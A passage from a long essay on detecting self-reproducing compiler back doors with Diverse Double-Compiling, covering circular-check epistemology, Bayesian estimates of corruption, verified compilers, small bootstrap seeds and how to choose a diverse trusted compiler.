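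The ratio isn't exactly 1, because attackers make mistakes. According to *trusting trust*, a set of online notes on the attack, a bug made Thompson's compiler grow by one zero byte each time it compiled itself. A regeneration check would have exposed it. But if one corrupt compiler in ten had a bug like this, and every clean compiler regenerated correctly, a pass would lower the chance of corruption only from 1% to 0.9%.

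The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* quotes the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid on this sort of check. He thought that using reason to show that reason is reliable would be as ridiculous as asking a man whether he is honest, since he would say yes either way.

Jonathan Vogel made the problem harder in 2000 with an example about a driver called Roxanne. The fuel gauge in her car is reliable, but she has no reason to think so. One day it reads "F", so she believes that the tank is full. She combines the reading with that belief and concludes that the gauge was right this time. After doing this on many days without ever looking in the tank, she notes that the gauge has been right every time and infers that it is reliable.

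Vogel was criticising reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Roxanne's eyesight is reliable, the gauge is in fact reliable, and so is generalising from many cases. Under reliabilism, every step of her argument therefore seems justified, even though the argument is plainly worthless. Philosophers call her procedure bootstrapping, which programmers also use to mean building a compiler using an earlier version of itself.

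Stewart Cohen argues that the problem arises for any theory that lets people form justified beliefs without first having a reason to think the process behind those beliefs is reliable. He calls the result easy knowledge. *First Reflections on the Problem of Easy Knowledge* (McBride, 2017) discusses an example in which Cohen's son wants a red table but worries that the one in the shop may be a white table under red lights. Cohen replies that the table looks red, so it is red, so it isn't a white table under red lights. The logic is fine, but it gives the son no new reason to be reassured.

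### No risk, no gain

One account of what has gone wrong applies directly to compilers. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, argues that an investigation that cannot undermine a claim cannot support it either. He calls an investigation "no-lose" if it meets three conditions:

1. At the start, the investigator has no justification for believing the claim.
2. She knows in advance that the investigation will not justify her in believing that the claim is false.
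3. She knows in advance that, if the claim is true, the investigation will justify her in believing it.

Titelbaum thinks that, apart from a few special cases such as memory loss, a correct theory of justification would make such investigations impossible. In his illustration, a king has heard an unreliable rumour that a visiting jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to tell the court true stories about his conquests, or to invent convincing ones if he has had none. The jester really is a ladies' man and spends the evening telling true stories. It would be absurd for the king to think he had confirmed the rumour, because he had arranged to hear such stories whether or not it was true.

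An attacker who writes a self-reproducing back door designs it to pass the regeneration check, so the tester sees a match whether or not the compiler is compromised.

Probability theory has its own version of Titelbaum's principle. A test with two possible results obeys this equation:

P(corrupt) = P(corrupt | pass) × P(pass) + P(corrupt | fail) × P(fail)

In the DDC example, a failure would have raised the chance of corruption to about 83%, because 9,500 of the 11,480 failures come from corrupt compilers. (This leaves out innocent mismatches.) The equation becomes:

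1% ≈ 0.05% × 98.9% + 83% × 1.1%

The prior is a weighted average of the two possible posteriors, so a pass can lower it only if a failure would have raised it. If every compiler passes the test, P(fail) is zero and the posterior after a pass equals the prior.

Bayes' rule also shows that Roxanne's reasoning fails at an early step. Once she has seen that the gauge reads "F", the claims "the tank is full" and "the gauge is right this time" are either both true or both false, so they have the same probability. If the reading is not evidence about whether the gauge works, her confidence in the gauge should not change, whether it is the first day or the hundredth.

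Passing DDC can reasonably make testers more confident in the trusted compiler, even though the test relies on it, because most corrupt trusted compilers would have caused a failure (1,980 out of 2,480 in the example). Similarly, if a car's fuel gauge agrees with a dipstick, the driver can reasonably trust both more, because a fault in either would probably have made them disagree.

### Replies to the ban on circular checks

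Some philosophers think a strict ban on bootstrapping rules out too much. Titelbaum reports James Van Cleve's argument that any theory that forbids it will lead to scepticism. Checking every source with another leads to the same regress as testing every trusted base, and eventually we run out of sources or go in a circle. *Easy Knowledge Revisited* (2025) asks why a legitimate method shouldn't be able to certify itself.

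According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, William Alston held that perception's own track record can justify a person in believing that perception is reliable, provided that it is in fact reliable. But he admitted that the same could be said of crystal balls. If a crystal ball is reliable, its record will show that it is. Such an argument doesn't help anyone decide which sources to use, so it doesn't help a tester choose between compilers.

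Titelbaum describes several ways for a theory to avoid no-lose investigations without giving up on knowledge. One is to deny that justification always carries over from a set of beliefs to whatever follows from them. Another, which Crispin Wright defends, is to say that people are entitled to rely on a few basic sources, such as perception, without evidence. It would be strange to extend that entitlement to a particular C compiler, even if it may be the best anyone can do for eyesight. A third is to hold that people who lack justification are always in a position to notice. The use of Bayes' rule here is close to this last view, because it counts as evidence only what the tester can observe, which includes the fact that two files match but not why they match.

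Vogel wasn't convinced that Roxanne's procedure was defective because it could only have one outcome. The process by which people know that they are conscious can only give the answer "yes", and it is surely reliable. Titelbaum replies that there is no earlier time at which a person can know things but lacks justification for believing that she is conscious, so the first of his conditions fails. People don't have that kind of justification for trusting a compiler from the start.

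In *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, Barnett (2013) imagines a visitor to an island where knights answer questions correctly, knaves answer incorrectly and fools answer at random. The visitor asks a stranger whether he is a knight, and believes him when he says yes. Barnett argues that the visitor shouldn't believe the stranger about anything yet, including the weather. Asking the stranger about himself is one example of trusting a source without a prior reason to think it reliable, so circularity may not be the problem.

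If Barnett is right, avoiding circularity isn't enough to make a test good. DDC isn't circular in the way that self-regeneration is, but a tester who knew nothing about the trusted compiler would still not be justified in relying on it. Similarly, the tester can't use the formula without first assigning m a value. That value can be a probability well short of certainty, which makes an endless regress less of a threat in practice.

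A source's own output is occasionally useful evidence of its reliability. *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* agrees that it is foolish to let a crystal ball confirm its own reliability, and dogmatic to believe that a witness is reliable just because he says so. But a critical listener can judge a witness's reliability from a long and detailed account. This is compatible with Titelbaum's principle, because a dishonest witness who talks for long enough may contradict himself. The extra bytes in Thompson's compiler were a contradiction of this kind. The value of such a check depends on how often a dishonest source would fail it, and a competent attacker will have tried the regeneration check before releasing anything.

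### When nobody knows how often compilers are corrupt

The 1% prior in the example has no data behind it. A bank can count forged notes, but nobody has a large sample of compilers with a reliable record of which ones were corrupt. One commenter on LWN pointed out that some real attacks are known, such as XcodeGhost, which used tampered copies of Apple's programming tools, but that many of the companies and government agencies that develop attacks have large budgets and keep much of their work secret. The most successful attacks are those that nobody has found, so counting the known ones doesn't give a reliable prior.

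Because "1 in 2,000" is calculated from guesses, it is fair to criticize anyone who reports that figure alone. But we can use the formula to see which conclusions hold when the guesses change. The table below gives the chance that a compiler is corrupt after it passes, for a range of priors and values of m. It keeps the 0.2% figure fixed because changing it has little effect.

| Prior chance of corruption | m = 0.2% | m = 1% | m = 5% | m = 25% |
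|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 49,000 | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 400 |
| 10% | 1 in 4,500 | 1 in 900 | 1 in 180 | 1 in 37 |
| 50% | 1 in 500 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 21 | 1 in 5 |

The answers range from 1 in 5 to 1 in 500,000, so someone who doesn't know which row or column applies should not quote a single number. The most reassuring entries deserve the least confidence, because the chance of a mistake in the reasoning could easily exceed 1 in 500,000.

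A tester who doesn't know the prior can still report the likelihood ratio. If m is 5%, a pass divides the odds of corruption by about 20 in every row. Readers who disagree about how common corrupt compilers are can agree on this factor and apply it to their own priors.

Upper limits on the prior and m also give an upper limit on the chance of corruption after a pass. Suppose the tester judges that the prior is at most 10% and m is at most 25%. Then the chance of corruption after a pass is at most about 1 in 37. This is a much weaker claim than "1 in 2,000", but it needs much less evidence. It will be enough for some purposes, and for others the tester will need to do more work.

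The tester can also start with an acceptable risk and work backwards. Getting from a prior of 1% to a posterior of 1 in 10,000 requires m to be about 1% or less. With a prior of 10%, m has to be about 0.09% or less. Judging whether a trusted compiler meets such a requirement may be easier than finding an exact value for m.

Ranges can't replace evidence altogether. If the tester allows the prior to be anything between 0% and 100%, the posterior can also be anything in that range, unless m is zero. Someone almost certain that a compiler is corrupt will still think so after a pass with an m of 5%. Most people would accept some upper limit on the prior, since such attacks take effort and risk discovery.

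An upper limit on m is harder to establish. If the tester cannot rule out that m is 100%, the worst case after a pass is no better than before the test, and DDC provides no more assurance than the regeneration check. The limit has to come from evidence about the trusted base, such as who made it and whether the same attacker could have reached it.

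## Checking the trusted component itself

A tester who needs an upper limit on m can start by examining the trusted compiler. Somebody may have proved it correct, it may come from something small enough to read, or the tester can run DDC on it using another compiler. All of this takes a lot of work and still leaves something unproven.

### Verified compilers

Monniaux and Boulmé explain in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) that CompCert's proof applies only if CompCert successfully compiles the C program and the program never does anything the C standard leaves undefined, such as reading past the end of an array.

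The proof covers the middle of the compiler, which has 16 passes and ten intermediate languages. CompCert's developers gave each language an exact mathematical meaning and proved that every pass preserves the meaning of the program, so the whole sequence does too.

If CompCert fails to compile a program, a DDC tester loses time but can't get a false pass, because there is no stage1. A comment under the blog post *Trust, But Verify* mentions missing cases in which CompCert stopped with an internal error. It is harder to rule out undefined behavior in sP while it compiles sA.

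The proof leaves out most of the steps that read C source code and the last steps, which expand and print the assembly instructions. Random testing found bugs in both places. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues wrote Csmith, a program that generates random C programs with only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code for some valid program.

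Csmith found six bugs in CompCert's unproved front end that made it generate wrong code. One made a function return 0 instead of 1 because CompCert mishandled a comparison with −1. Two other bugs arose because the formal description of the PowerPC processor didn't specify that a certain offset must fit in 16 bits. CompCert therefore produced an instruction with an offset of −44,432, which the assembler rejected. But CompCert had none of the middle-stage errors that Csmith had found in every other compiler tested. After about six years of processor time, the version of CompCert then in development was the only tested compiler in which Csmith couldn't find wrong-code errors.

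Monniaux and Boulmé looked at the bugs reported up to 2022 and also found none in the proved parts. Most were in the final steps. One offshoot of CompCert printed the instruction "nand" as "and". In CompCert itself, a routine for copying memory produced wrong code on four kinds of processor. The formal descriptions of some processors also contained errors. These did no harm at the time, but they could have let a developer add an optimization that was proved correct and still generated wrong code.

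This is good evidence that proofs prevent honest mistakes, but much weaker evidence about attacks, because a random program will almost never match a trigger such as the source code of `login`. The proof is also about CompCert's text in Coq, while the tester runs an executable. Coq translates the text into OCaml, which the OCaml compiler turns into the executable. CompCert's output then goes through an assembler and a linker from another toolchain, such as GCC's. A corrupt assembler could add a back door to stage1 even if every proved step worked correctly. AbsInt's *The structure of CompCert* describes a separate tool, Valex, that checks the final executable against CompCert's internal version of the assembly code. A corrupt assembler would have to get past Valex too, but Valex is available only for certain processors.

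CakeML, a verified compiler for a version of the language ML, needs no assembler because it produces machine code itself. Its developers also avoided compiling it with an unproven compiler. According to *Computational Logic* (2017), they used HOL4, a program for constructing and checking proofs, to translate the compiler into machine code. Users must still trust HOL4, the computer it ran on, and the formal models of the processors. CakeML can target six processor architectures, according to *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025).

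The main drawback of verified compilers for DDC is that they can compile only a limited range of programs. Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* (2023) points out that building GCC has required a C++ compiler since version 4.8.0, and CompCert only compiles C. A tester would have to use CompCert to build an older GCC and work upwards from there, reviewing the older source code as well. The speed of CompCert's code hardly matters for a compiler that the tester uses once, and CompCert's manual puts it at about 90% of what GCC 11 achieves at optimization level 1 on 64-bit ARM.

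### A seed small enough to read

Guix is a Linux distribution whose developers want to build everything from source. In 2023 they announced that they could trace more than 22,000 packages back to a 357-byte program called hex0. Hex0 skips comments and converts each pair of hexadecimal digits into one byte. The pair `58`, for example, becomes an x86 instruction that takes a value off the stack. Hex0's source code lists its own bytes with explanations beside them, so a patient reader with a processor manual can check the whole program.

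Hex0 builds a slightly more capable tool, which builds another, and so on up to a simple C compiler called M2-Planet. M2-Planet compiles Mes, a Scheme interpreter of about 5,000 lines that comes with its own C compiler. Mes compiles tcc, which leads to GCC 2.95.3 and eventually to GCC 4.9.4.

Hiding a compiler back door in the seed, hex0, would be very hard. The code Thompson added to his compiler took up 2,194 bytes, about six times the size of hex0, and a back door in hex0 would also have to survive many intermediate tools before it reached GCC. The rest of the chain still needs reviewing, including very old versions of GCC and a version of tcc with 31 patches. Anyone reading hex0 also needs a program to display its bytes, and that program could hide a back door, as Thompson's disassembler did. Displaying the bytes on several unrelated machines would reduce this risk.

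Guix also used a 25 MiB Guile binary, about 73,000 times the size of hex0, as the driver that ran the first builds. A corrupt driver could replace the output of an uncorrupted tool. The developers also mentioned the Linux kernel as an open problem. At the time, the chain worked only on x86 machines.

The announcement discloses all of this, but a reader who remembers only "357 bytes" will underestimate the trusted base, because that figure covers what the packages are built from and excludes some of the programs that ran while Guix was building them.

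### Making an inventory

Farid Zakaria's *A C++ toolchain from 357 bytes, in Bazel* (August 2026) describes a similar chain, from hex0 to the C++ compiler Clang 22.1.8. It works with Bazel, a software build tool. Zakaria had given up on an earlier attempt in 2024 and used a large language model to write the rest. To check the result, Zakaria used it to build two existing C++ libraries, and all 236 tests passed. Such tests can find ordinary mistakes in the model's work but are unlikely to find a back door.

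Zakaria also automated part of the inventory with a check that examines every action in the build. The check fails if an action runs a program that the toolchain didn't build, apart from listed exceptions. The two exceptions were the hex0 seed and bash, the shell already installed on the machine. A shell is a program that runs commands and scripts. Bazel's rule for running scripts takes the shell's location as text, so Bazel doesn't count the shell as an input to the build, and Zakaria couldn't substitute one that the toolchain had built.

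An inventory of declared inputs would have missed bash. Zakaria found it by checking which programs the actions run. But this method misses Bazel, which starts the actions, and the kernel, on which they run.

The tester should therefore go through the run step by step and ask what program ran, where its executable came from, what started it, what it ran on and which files it could change. Suppose a tester uses CompCert as the trusted compiler for an old, C-only version of GCC. The inventory might begin like this:

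| Item | What it does | Evidence for it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert's proved passes | Translate most of the way from sP to assembly code | Proof and random testing | Evidence that the executable matches the proved text |
| CompCert's unproved steps | Read sP and print the assembly code | Testing and review | Proof; both places have had bugs |
| Coq | Checked CompCert's proof | Long use and a second checking program | Proof of Coq itself; people have found about one critical bug a year |
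| OCaml compiler | Made CompCert's executable | The match that Courant and colleagues obtained for the 2018 release | Similar tests of other releases |
| Assembler and linker | Turn the assembly code into stage1 | Valex, on some processors | Reason to think that GCC's attacker couldn't reach them |
| Shell and build scripts | Start each step | Scripts that people can read | Evidence about the shell's executable |
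| Kernel and processor | Run everything | Ordinary use | Evidence against deliberate tampering |
| Comparison tool | Compares stage2 with cA | Easy to repeat with other tools | Little, if the tester repeats it on a separate machine |

Each of these items could contribute to m, though most have nothing to do with the quality of CompCert's proof. The assembler deserves particular attention because it may come from the same toolchain as the compiler under test, and an attacker who can corrupt one may well be able to corrupt the other. Replacing the assembler might reduce m more than proving another part of CompCert would.

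### Testing the trusted compiler with another compiler

The tester can also run DDC on the trusted compiler, using another compiler, and then check that compiler the same way. But this chain of checks must either stop at a compiler that nobody has tested or return to one already used.

Developers have applied DDC to the C compiler in Mes, which Guix used as a ready-made binary before it switched to hex0. Wheeler reports that they rebuilt it on three Linux distributions, using three major versions of GCC, and later with tcc. The results were bit-for-bit identical. Wheeler thinks this increases confidence only somewhat, because the systems had so much in common, including GCC and the Linux kernel. The test is also nearly circular, since Guix used Mes to build GCC from source and the developers had used GCC to check Mes.

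Suppose compiler A passes DDC with B as the trusted compiler, and B passes with C. Assume the source code is good and the rest of the trusted base works. If A is corrupt, B must be corrupt too, or A would have failed the test. By the same reasoning, C is corrupt as well. So if C is clean, all three are clean, but nobody has tested C.

The tester now tests C with A as the trusted compiler, and C passes. If any of the three compilers is corrupt, the compiler used to test it must also be corrupt, and so must the one used to test that. The three tests together therefore rule out corruption in only one or two of the compilers, but they can't rule out an attacker who has corrupted all three in a coordinated way, so that each hides the corruption in the compiler it is used to test.

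The third test is useful to somebody who relies on C, which previously had no evidence in its favour. It adds less for somebody who only uses A. After the first two tests, A could be corrupt only if B and C were too, and the third test doesn't change that. The third pass is further evidence against corruption in A only because a corrupt A would have to hide the corruption in C to pass, and the attacker might not have designed it to do so.

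Proofs can form loops too. Researchers used HOL4 to prove the CakeML compiler correct, and CakeML could in principle compile HOL4, which is written in ML. *Metamath Zero* (2019) points out that this loop was incomplete because CakeML didn't support enough of ML to run HOL4. Completing it would still leave HOL4 in the trusted base. *Specifying verified x86 software from scratch* (2019) argues that a bug in a proof program could let someone prove that the program has no bug.

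### Harmless for one input

Under Wheeler's definition of "trusted", a compiler that puts a back door into every login program can still serve as cT if it translates sP correctly.

Most compilers with ordinary bugs can meet this requirement. When Yang and colleagues ran a million random programs through several compilers, GCC 4.5.0 had a wrong-code rate of about 0.005%. The rate for real compiler source code could be quite different, but a compiler can have many bugs and still translate most programs correctly.

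A low error rate is little help in estimating m, because an attacker who wants to defeat DDC will deliberately make sP the trigger, so cT could compile a million other programs perfectly and still mistranslate sP.

The narrow requirement makes the tester's job smaller. The tester only has to rule out any trigger in cT that responds to sP and leads to an exact copy of cA, rather than every possible trigger. The most direct way would be to prove that cT's translation of sP is correct, without considering how cT works.

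According to *Compiling seL4 with CompCert*, the developers of seL4, a formally verified operating-system kernel, compile it with GCC and then use other tools to prove that the machine code keeps the meaning of the C source. They therefore don't have to trust GCC, which nobody has proved correct. They had tried the verified compiler CompCert, but the kernel ran more slowly, and they couldn't be certain that CompCert's proof and their own made the same assumptions about C.

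If a tester could prove in the same way that stage1 matches sP, they would no longer have to trust cT. They would instead have to trust the tools that checked the proof, and they would need an exact mathematical definition of what sP means. That would take a great deal of work for a large compiler. Choosing a cT so unlike the compiler under test that a matching trigger is improbable takes much less work, but it doesn't give a proof.

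### Why not use the trusted compiler for everything?

Wheeler gives several practical reasons to keep the compiler under test even when the tester has another one that can be trusted. The trusted compiler may be slow, produce slow programs, target the wrong processor, cost too much, have an inconvenient licence or lack features that people need. Courant and colleagues' OCaml interpreter, for example, was good enough for a test but would be far too slow for everyday work.

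Everyday use also requires much more trust, because a general-purpose compiler has to be safe for every program it compiles, including `login`. A tester may have good evidence about how the compiler handles sP but almost none about how it handles other programs.

Wheeler's main objection to switching compilers is that it only changes which executable people have to trust completely. They could end up worse off if the old compiler was clean and the new one is corrupt. DDC instead uses the second compiler to check the first, so an attacker has to corrupt both.

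A more cautious suggestion is to use cT once, to build stage2, and then use stage2 instead of cA. But a tester who has built stage2 only has to compare it with cA to complete DDC. If the two files are identical, it doesn't matter which one the tester uses. If they differ, the tester has a reason to investigate, which they would have missed by installing stage2 without comparing the files.

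## Choosing a trusted component unlike the thing tested

A tester who can't prove that cT translates sP correctly can still look for a cT that is unlikely to contain the same back door as the compiler under test. The choice depends on how a back door could get into both. The two compilers may share corrupted code. One may have compiled the other and passed on its corruption. An attacker may have broken into each separately. Or both may rely on something corrupted, such as an assembler, an operating system or a processor.

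Wheeler describes four kinds of diversity that make a shared fault less likely: differences in implementation, time, environment and source code. Each makes some shared faults less likely but does little about others, so he suggests combining them.

### Different code, different machines and altered input

Diversity of implementation means choosing a trusted compiler, cT, that shares little or no code with the compiler under test or its parent. If they all descend from one older compiler, they could all contain a back door from it.

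Separate source code isn't enough, because this kind of corruption exists only in executables. Wheeler adds that, ideally, no version of the suspect compiler ever compiled any version of cT, even when cT's developers were first getting it to run. A corrupt compiler could have planted code in cT that reinfects the suspect compiler when cT compiles its source. He thinks this would be hard, partly because developers usually use another compiler to get a new one running early on, when an attacker may not know that the new compiler exists. The most likely hiding place would be the routines that read and write files, but programmers trying to improve speed are fairly likely to read the machine code of those routines.

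An attacker can still break into two unrelated compilers, or corrupt an assembler that both of them use. Running the test in a different environment guards against the corrupted assembler. By "environment", Wheeler means everything that supports the compiler, including the processor, the operating system and the libraries. A back door in one operating system can't affect a test that runs on another, and a payload made of x86 instructions won't work on a different kind of processor. Changing the environment doesn't protect against a back door in the trusted compiler, cT, if that back door can still run in the new environment.

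A tester without a second kind of machine can emulate one in software. The trusted base then includes the emulator and the computer it runs on, but an attacker would have trouble preparing for an emulator written specially for the test. Wheeler also recommends running nothing else on the machine and keeping it off the network as far as possible.

Apart from time, the remaining option is to alter the source code before cT compiles it. Draper in 1984 and McDermott in 1988 proposed versions of this. A trigger has to recognise its target, so the tester changes sP's appearance but not its meaning, for example by renaming variables, reordering statements where order doesn't matter, or translating the program into another language. Stage1 should still behave the same way, so the test should still end in a match if no compiler has been subverted.

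The malicious Lisp compiler in Wheeler's experiment shows how well this can work. It compared its input with a stored copy of the compiler's source and acted only if the two were equal, so renaming one variable would have disabled the attack. Changing the spacing would not have, because the compiler made the comparison after reading the text into lists. A more careful attacker would write a looser trigger, perhaps one that looks for a few distinctive steps in the program, which might survive any amount of renaming.

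McDermott's version goes further and changes what the program does. The tester might add a text formatter to the compiler, so that it produces a formatted document along with each executable, then discard the document. The extra code may disrupt a trigger or payload. But whatever makes the changes or removes the unwanted output becomes part of cT and has to be trusted too.

### Why an older compiler is better evidence

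A trigger for a particular program is hard to write before the program exists. So if the trusted compiler cT and its environment are much older than the suspect compiler and unrelated to it, they are unlikely to contain a trigger for the suspect compiler or a payload that would reproduce its back door bit for bit.

The one way around this is for somebody writing the newer compiler to deliberately include code that sets off a trigger in the old one. But they would need to control the new compiler's source and know about the old trigger, and the old payload would have to do something useful to a program its author had never seen. The attack would also leave some trace in source code that reviewers can read.

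A newer compiler gives less assurance because an attacker could have studied the older one and added triggers for it and many other existing compilers. Wheeler still thinks such a test has some value, since the attacker has to corrupt both compilers.

The argument depends on the age of the actual copy the tester runs. A file's date is easy to change, and a program first released in 1995 may have reached the tester through a server that somebody broke into last year. Wheeler prefers protected original media, such as the disc the compiler came on. Otherwise, testers can compare copies different people have kept independently. They can also check cryptographic hashes, preferably from more than one algorithm in case somebody breaks one. A hash helps establish age only if somebody recorded it at the time, because a hash computed today from a tampered file will match that file.

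An old version of the suspect compiler can probably compile the source code, but using it as the trusted compiler makes the test weaker, since both versions may have inherited the corruption from an earlier one. Wheeler considers the test stronger if the compiler has changed so much that the new version is practically a different program.

A trusted compiler from a different period can also be harder to use, because compilers often don't work with source code much older or newer than they are. GCC 4.3, which came with Wheeler's Linux system, couldn't compile the source code of GCC 3.1.1. A tester may have to patch the source code or add a preprocessing step, and then review that change as well.

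### Choosing late, in secret or at random

Wheeler points out that DDC can reverse the usual advantage of attackers, who need to find only one weakness while defenders have to protect many things. The tester needs only one sound compiler and environment. An attacker who doesn't know which ones the tester will use has to corrupt every likely candidate in advance, and all of the corruptions must have exactly the same effect on stage2.

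The attacker's work grows quickly with the number of compilers that testers might use. If they might use any of five compilers to check any other, the attacker, to be safe, has to make each compiler recognise its own source code, so that the corruption survives, and the source code of the other four. That takes 25 triggers, or n² for n compilers. Every new release may break some triggers, and each additional corrupt compiler gives somebody another chance to discover the attack.

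The tester can make the choice harder to guess by waiting until the suspect compiler has been released, by writing a compiler that nobody else has seen, or by drawing one at random. The earlier figures give an estimate of how much this changes m. In that example, 1 in 10 attackers corrupted other compilers too, and half of those had corrupted the tester's choice in a matching way, so m was 5%. If the tester always uses the same compiler and says so, the attackers who corrupt other compilers will concentrate on it, and m could approach 10%. If the tester draws at random from ten suitable compilers, and such an attacker has corrupted two of them, m is 0.1 × 2/10 = 2%.

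This advantage disappears if there are few candidates. If only two compilers can build sP, the parent compiler's source code, the attacker doesn't need to guess which one the tester will trust. Candidates can be hard to find. Intel's compiler couldn't easily build any of the three newer versions of GCC that Wheeler tried first.

The benefit of choosing a compiler at random also disappears if the candidates share a dependency. An attacker can defeat ten compilers at once by corrupting an assembler they all call or the server the tester downloads them from. Choosing late doesn't help either if the attacker can act even later, for example by tampering with the download after the tester requests a particular compiler. The tester should therefore collect all the candidates, disconnect the machine, and only then choose one at random.

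A random draw can also make the test worse. If one candidate has an m of 1% even when everybody knows about it, and nine others have an m of 10%, drawing from all ten gives an average m of 9.1%. The draw should include only candidates that are about equally good.

Keeping the compiler secret also prevents anyone else from repeating the test, so people who want to rely on the result have to trust the tester's account of a compiler they can't examine. The tester can publish the compiler afterwards, but using it again will then be less surprising.

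### Intel's compiler against GCC

Wheeler used Intel's icc 11.0 as the trusted compiler when he tested GCC 3.0.4. He chose it because it seemed reliable and supported many of GCC's additions to C. He gives two reasons to think it wouldn't contain a back door matching one in GCC.

Wheeler's first reason is that GCC and icc are probably very different inside, so an attacker would have had to write a separate back door for each. GCC's licence, the GNU General Public License, sets conditions on distributing programs that include GCC's code. Intel sold icc as a proprietary product and would have risked a serious copyright case if icc had contained much of GCC's code. Wheeler's second reason is that the compilers came from separate organisations, so the attacker would have had to get into both.

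Both arguments are reasonable but limited. The licensing argument is about what Intel would knowingly copy, so it is evidence that the source code is separate, but not much evidence of how Intel built its executables. If Intel ever compiled icc with GCC, a corrupt GCC could have corrupted icc without anybody breaking the licence. The organisational argument is good against an attack by an individual employee, but weaker against one by a government agency that could break into two companies.

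In other respects the test had little diversity. Wheeler ran everything on one x86 computer under Fedora 9, a Linux distribution, and left the assembler, the linker and the C library outside the test. He also used the latest icc to check a version of GCC that was several releases old, though a compiler older than that GCC would have been more helpful. He acknowledges that icc's trustworthiness didn't matter for this experiment, because he was testing whether DDC works on a large compiler. His suggestions for future work include using a much older operating system and a different processor.

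Using an unrelated compiler revealed a discrepancy in GCC's build process that a related one would have missed. According to GCC's instructions, the process recompiled the whole compiler in several stages, each using the result of the one before. But it actually compiled a library called libiberty with the initial compiler and then copied it forward, so the finished GCC contained code compiled by two different compilers. The initial compiler was an existing GCC in one route and icc in the other, so the copied parts differed and the test failed. If Wheeler had started both routes with the same GCC, the copied parts would have been identical and the test would have passed. He changed the process to rebuild the library, and the results then matched bit for bit.

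### GNU Mes on three distributions

The matching builds of Mes on Guix, Nix and Debian have the opposite weakness, because the computers belonged to different people but ran closely related software. According to GNU Guix's *Reproducible Builds Summit, 5th edition*, developers from the three distributions started the project at a meeting, and somebody from Arch soon joined. Their first comparison showed that Mes 0.21 included a file name from the system that built it, and Mes's developers agreed to fix this.

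*GNU Mes rebuild is definitely an application of DDC!* (Cascadian, 2020) quotes a message in which Wheeler said that the project definitely counted as DDC, but that the gain was limited because all three distributions had used GCC. The match is good evidence that nobody had tampered with just one distribution's copy of GCC, because the other two would have given a different result. It is much weaker evidence against a back door that every modern version of GCC might have inherited from an ancestor. The developers' later build with tcc would help if that copy of tcc had no GCC in its history, but Wheeler found the published details sketchy.

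Reproducible Builds (2019) described the work as early steps and announced plans to repeat it with Clang and with Microsoft's C compiler. Either compiler would add more diversity than another version of GCC on another Linux distribution.

### Starting from any of several shells

Zakaria's build from a 357-byte seed still depended on bash, the shell already on the machine. Laurent Huberdeau's master's thesis, *A fully reproducible C toolchain rooted on POSIX shell* (2026), makes the shell the starting point instead. The POSIX standard specifies how a shell should behave, and many shells follow it, including bash, dash, ksh and zsh.

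Huberdeau's program, pnut, is a C compiler with two versions. One, pnut-sh, translates C into a readable shell script. The other, pnut-exe, supports more of C and produces x86 machine code. Since pnut-sh can translate itself, it can be distributed as a script that any POSIX shell can run. udem-dlteam's *Pnut*, the project's documentation, describes the sequence:

1. A shell runs the pnut-sh script, which translates the source code of pnut-exe into another script.
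2. The shell runs that script to compile the same source code into machine code, which gives a much faster pnut-exe.
3. Pnut-exe builds a few basic utilities and compiles tcc.
4. Tcc recompiles itself several times, and can then be used to build GCC.

To add diversity, a tester can repeat the first two steps in several shells and check that every shell produces the same executable.

In February 2026, Huberdeau reported that pnut could build tcc and that he was packaging the steps so others could reproduce the result. The documentation likewise describes the scripts for tcc and GCC as unfinished. In a January discussion in GNU Guix's *IRC channel logs* (2026), he said that pnut could reproduce the tcc executable from live-bootstrap, a project that reaches tcc by a different route. This match is more informative than matching results from several runs of one chain, because the two routes use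 different early compilers.

A participant in the same discussion objected that starting a C compiler from a shell is circular, because all known POSIX shells are written in C and compiled with a C compiler. Huberdeau replied that testers could compare the results from different shells, because so many people had developed them independently. He added that anyone who starts from a trusted compiler will probably need a shell to run it anyway.

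His reply covers a back door in one shell, but not one that a compiler put into all of them. On an ordinary Linux system, the same GCC may well have compiled bash, dash, ksh and zsh. The attacker wouldn't need a different trigger for each shell, because a corrupt C library or kernel could recognise pnut's source code as the shell reads it, or alter the executable as the shell writes it. The results would still agree. Wheeler was worried about these same reading and writing routines.

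Testers can reduce this risk by choosing shells with different histories, such as one compiled with Clang and another from an old commercial Unix system. Pnut makes this fairly easy because its first two steps need only a shell and should work on any processor. However, the resulting pnut-exe needs an x86 machine, and a commenter on *The Design of a Self-Compiling C Transpiler Targeting POSIX Shell* notes that the full route to tcc works only on x86 Linux so far.

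### Compilers written by language models

A tester who can't find an unrelated compiler can write one, as Courant and colleagues did for OCaml, but that took one person about two months. Language models may greatly reduce this work. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler in two weeks in early 2026, without internet access, for just under $20,000. The compiler has about 100,000 lines of Rust and can build the Linux 6.9 kernel, the database SQLite and the video software FFmpeg.

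The kernel is too large for a failed build to reveal which file the new compiler got wrong, so Carlini used GCC as a "known-good compiler oracle". GCC compiled a random selection of most of the files, and the new compiler compiled the rest. If the kernel then worked, the fault wasn't in the files the new compiler had compiled.

This dependence is probably not very serious for DDC. The comparisons may have pushed the new compiler towards GCC's behaviour, including some of its ordinary mistakes. But they mainly gave the models feedback on whether a kernel worked, and it is hard to see how that feedback could carry a hidden back door from GCC's executable into Rust source code.

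Claude was presumably trained on the source code of existing compilers, so its compiler may resemble them. Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM, called Claude's compiler a "competent textbook implementation" in a review published by Modular. Derek Jones, who has written several commercial compilers, reports in Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* that he searched for some of its comments elsewhere and found no matches. Even extensive copying from public source code wouldn't transfer a back door of Thompson's kind, because the source code doesn't contain it.

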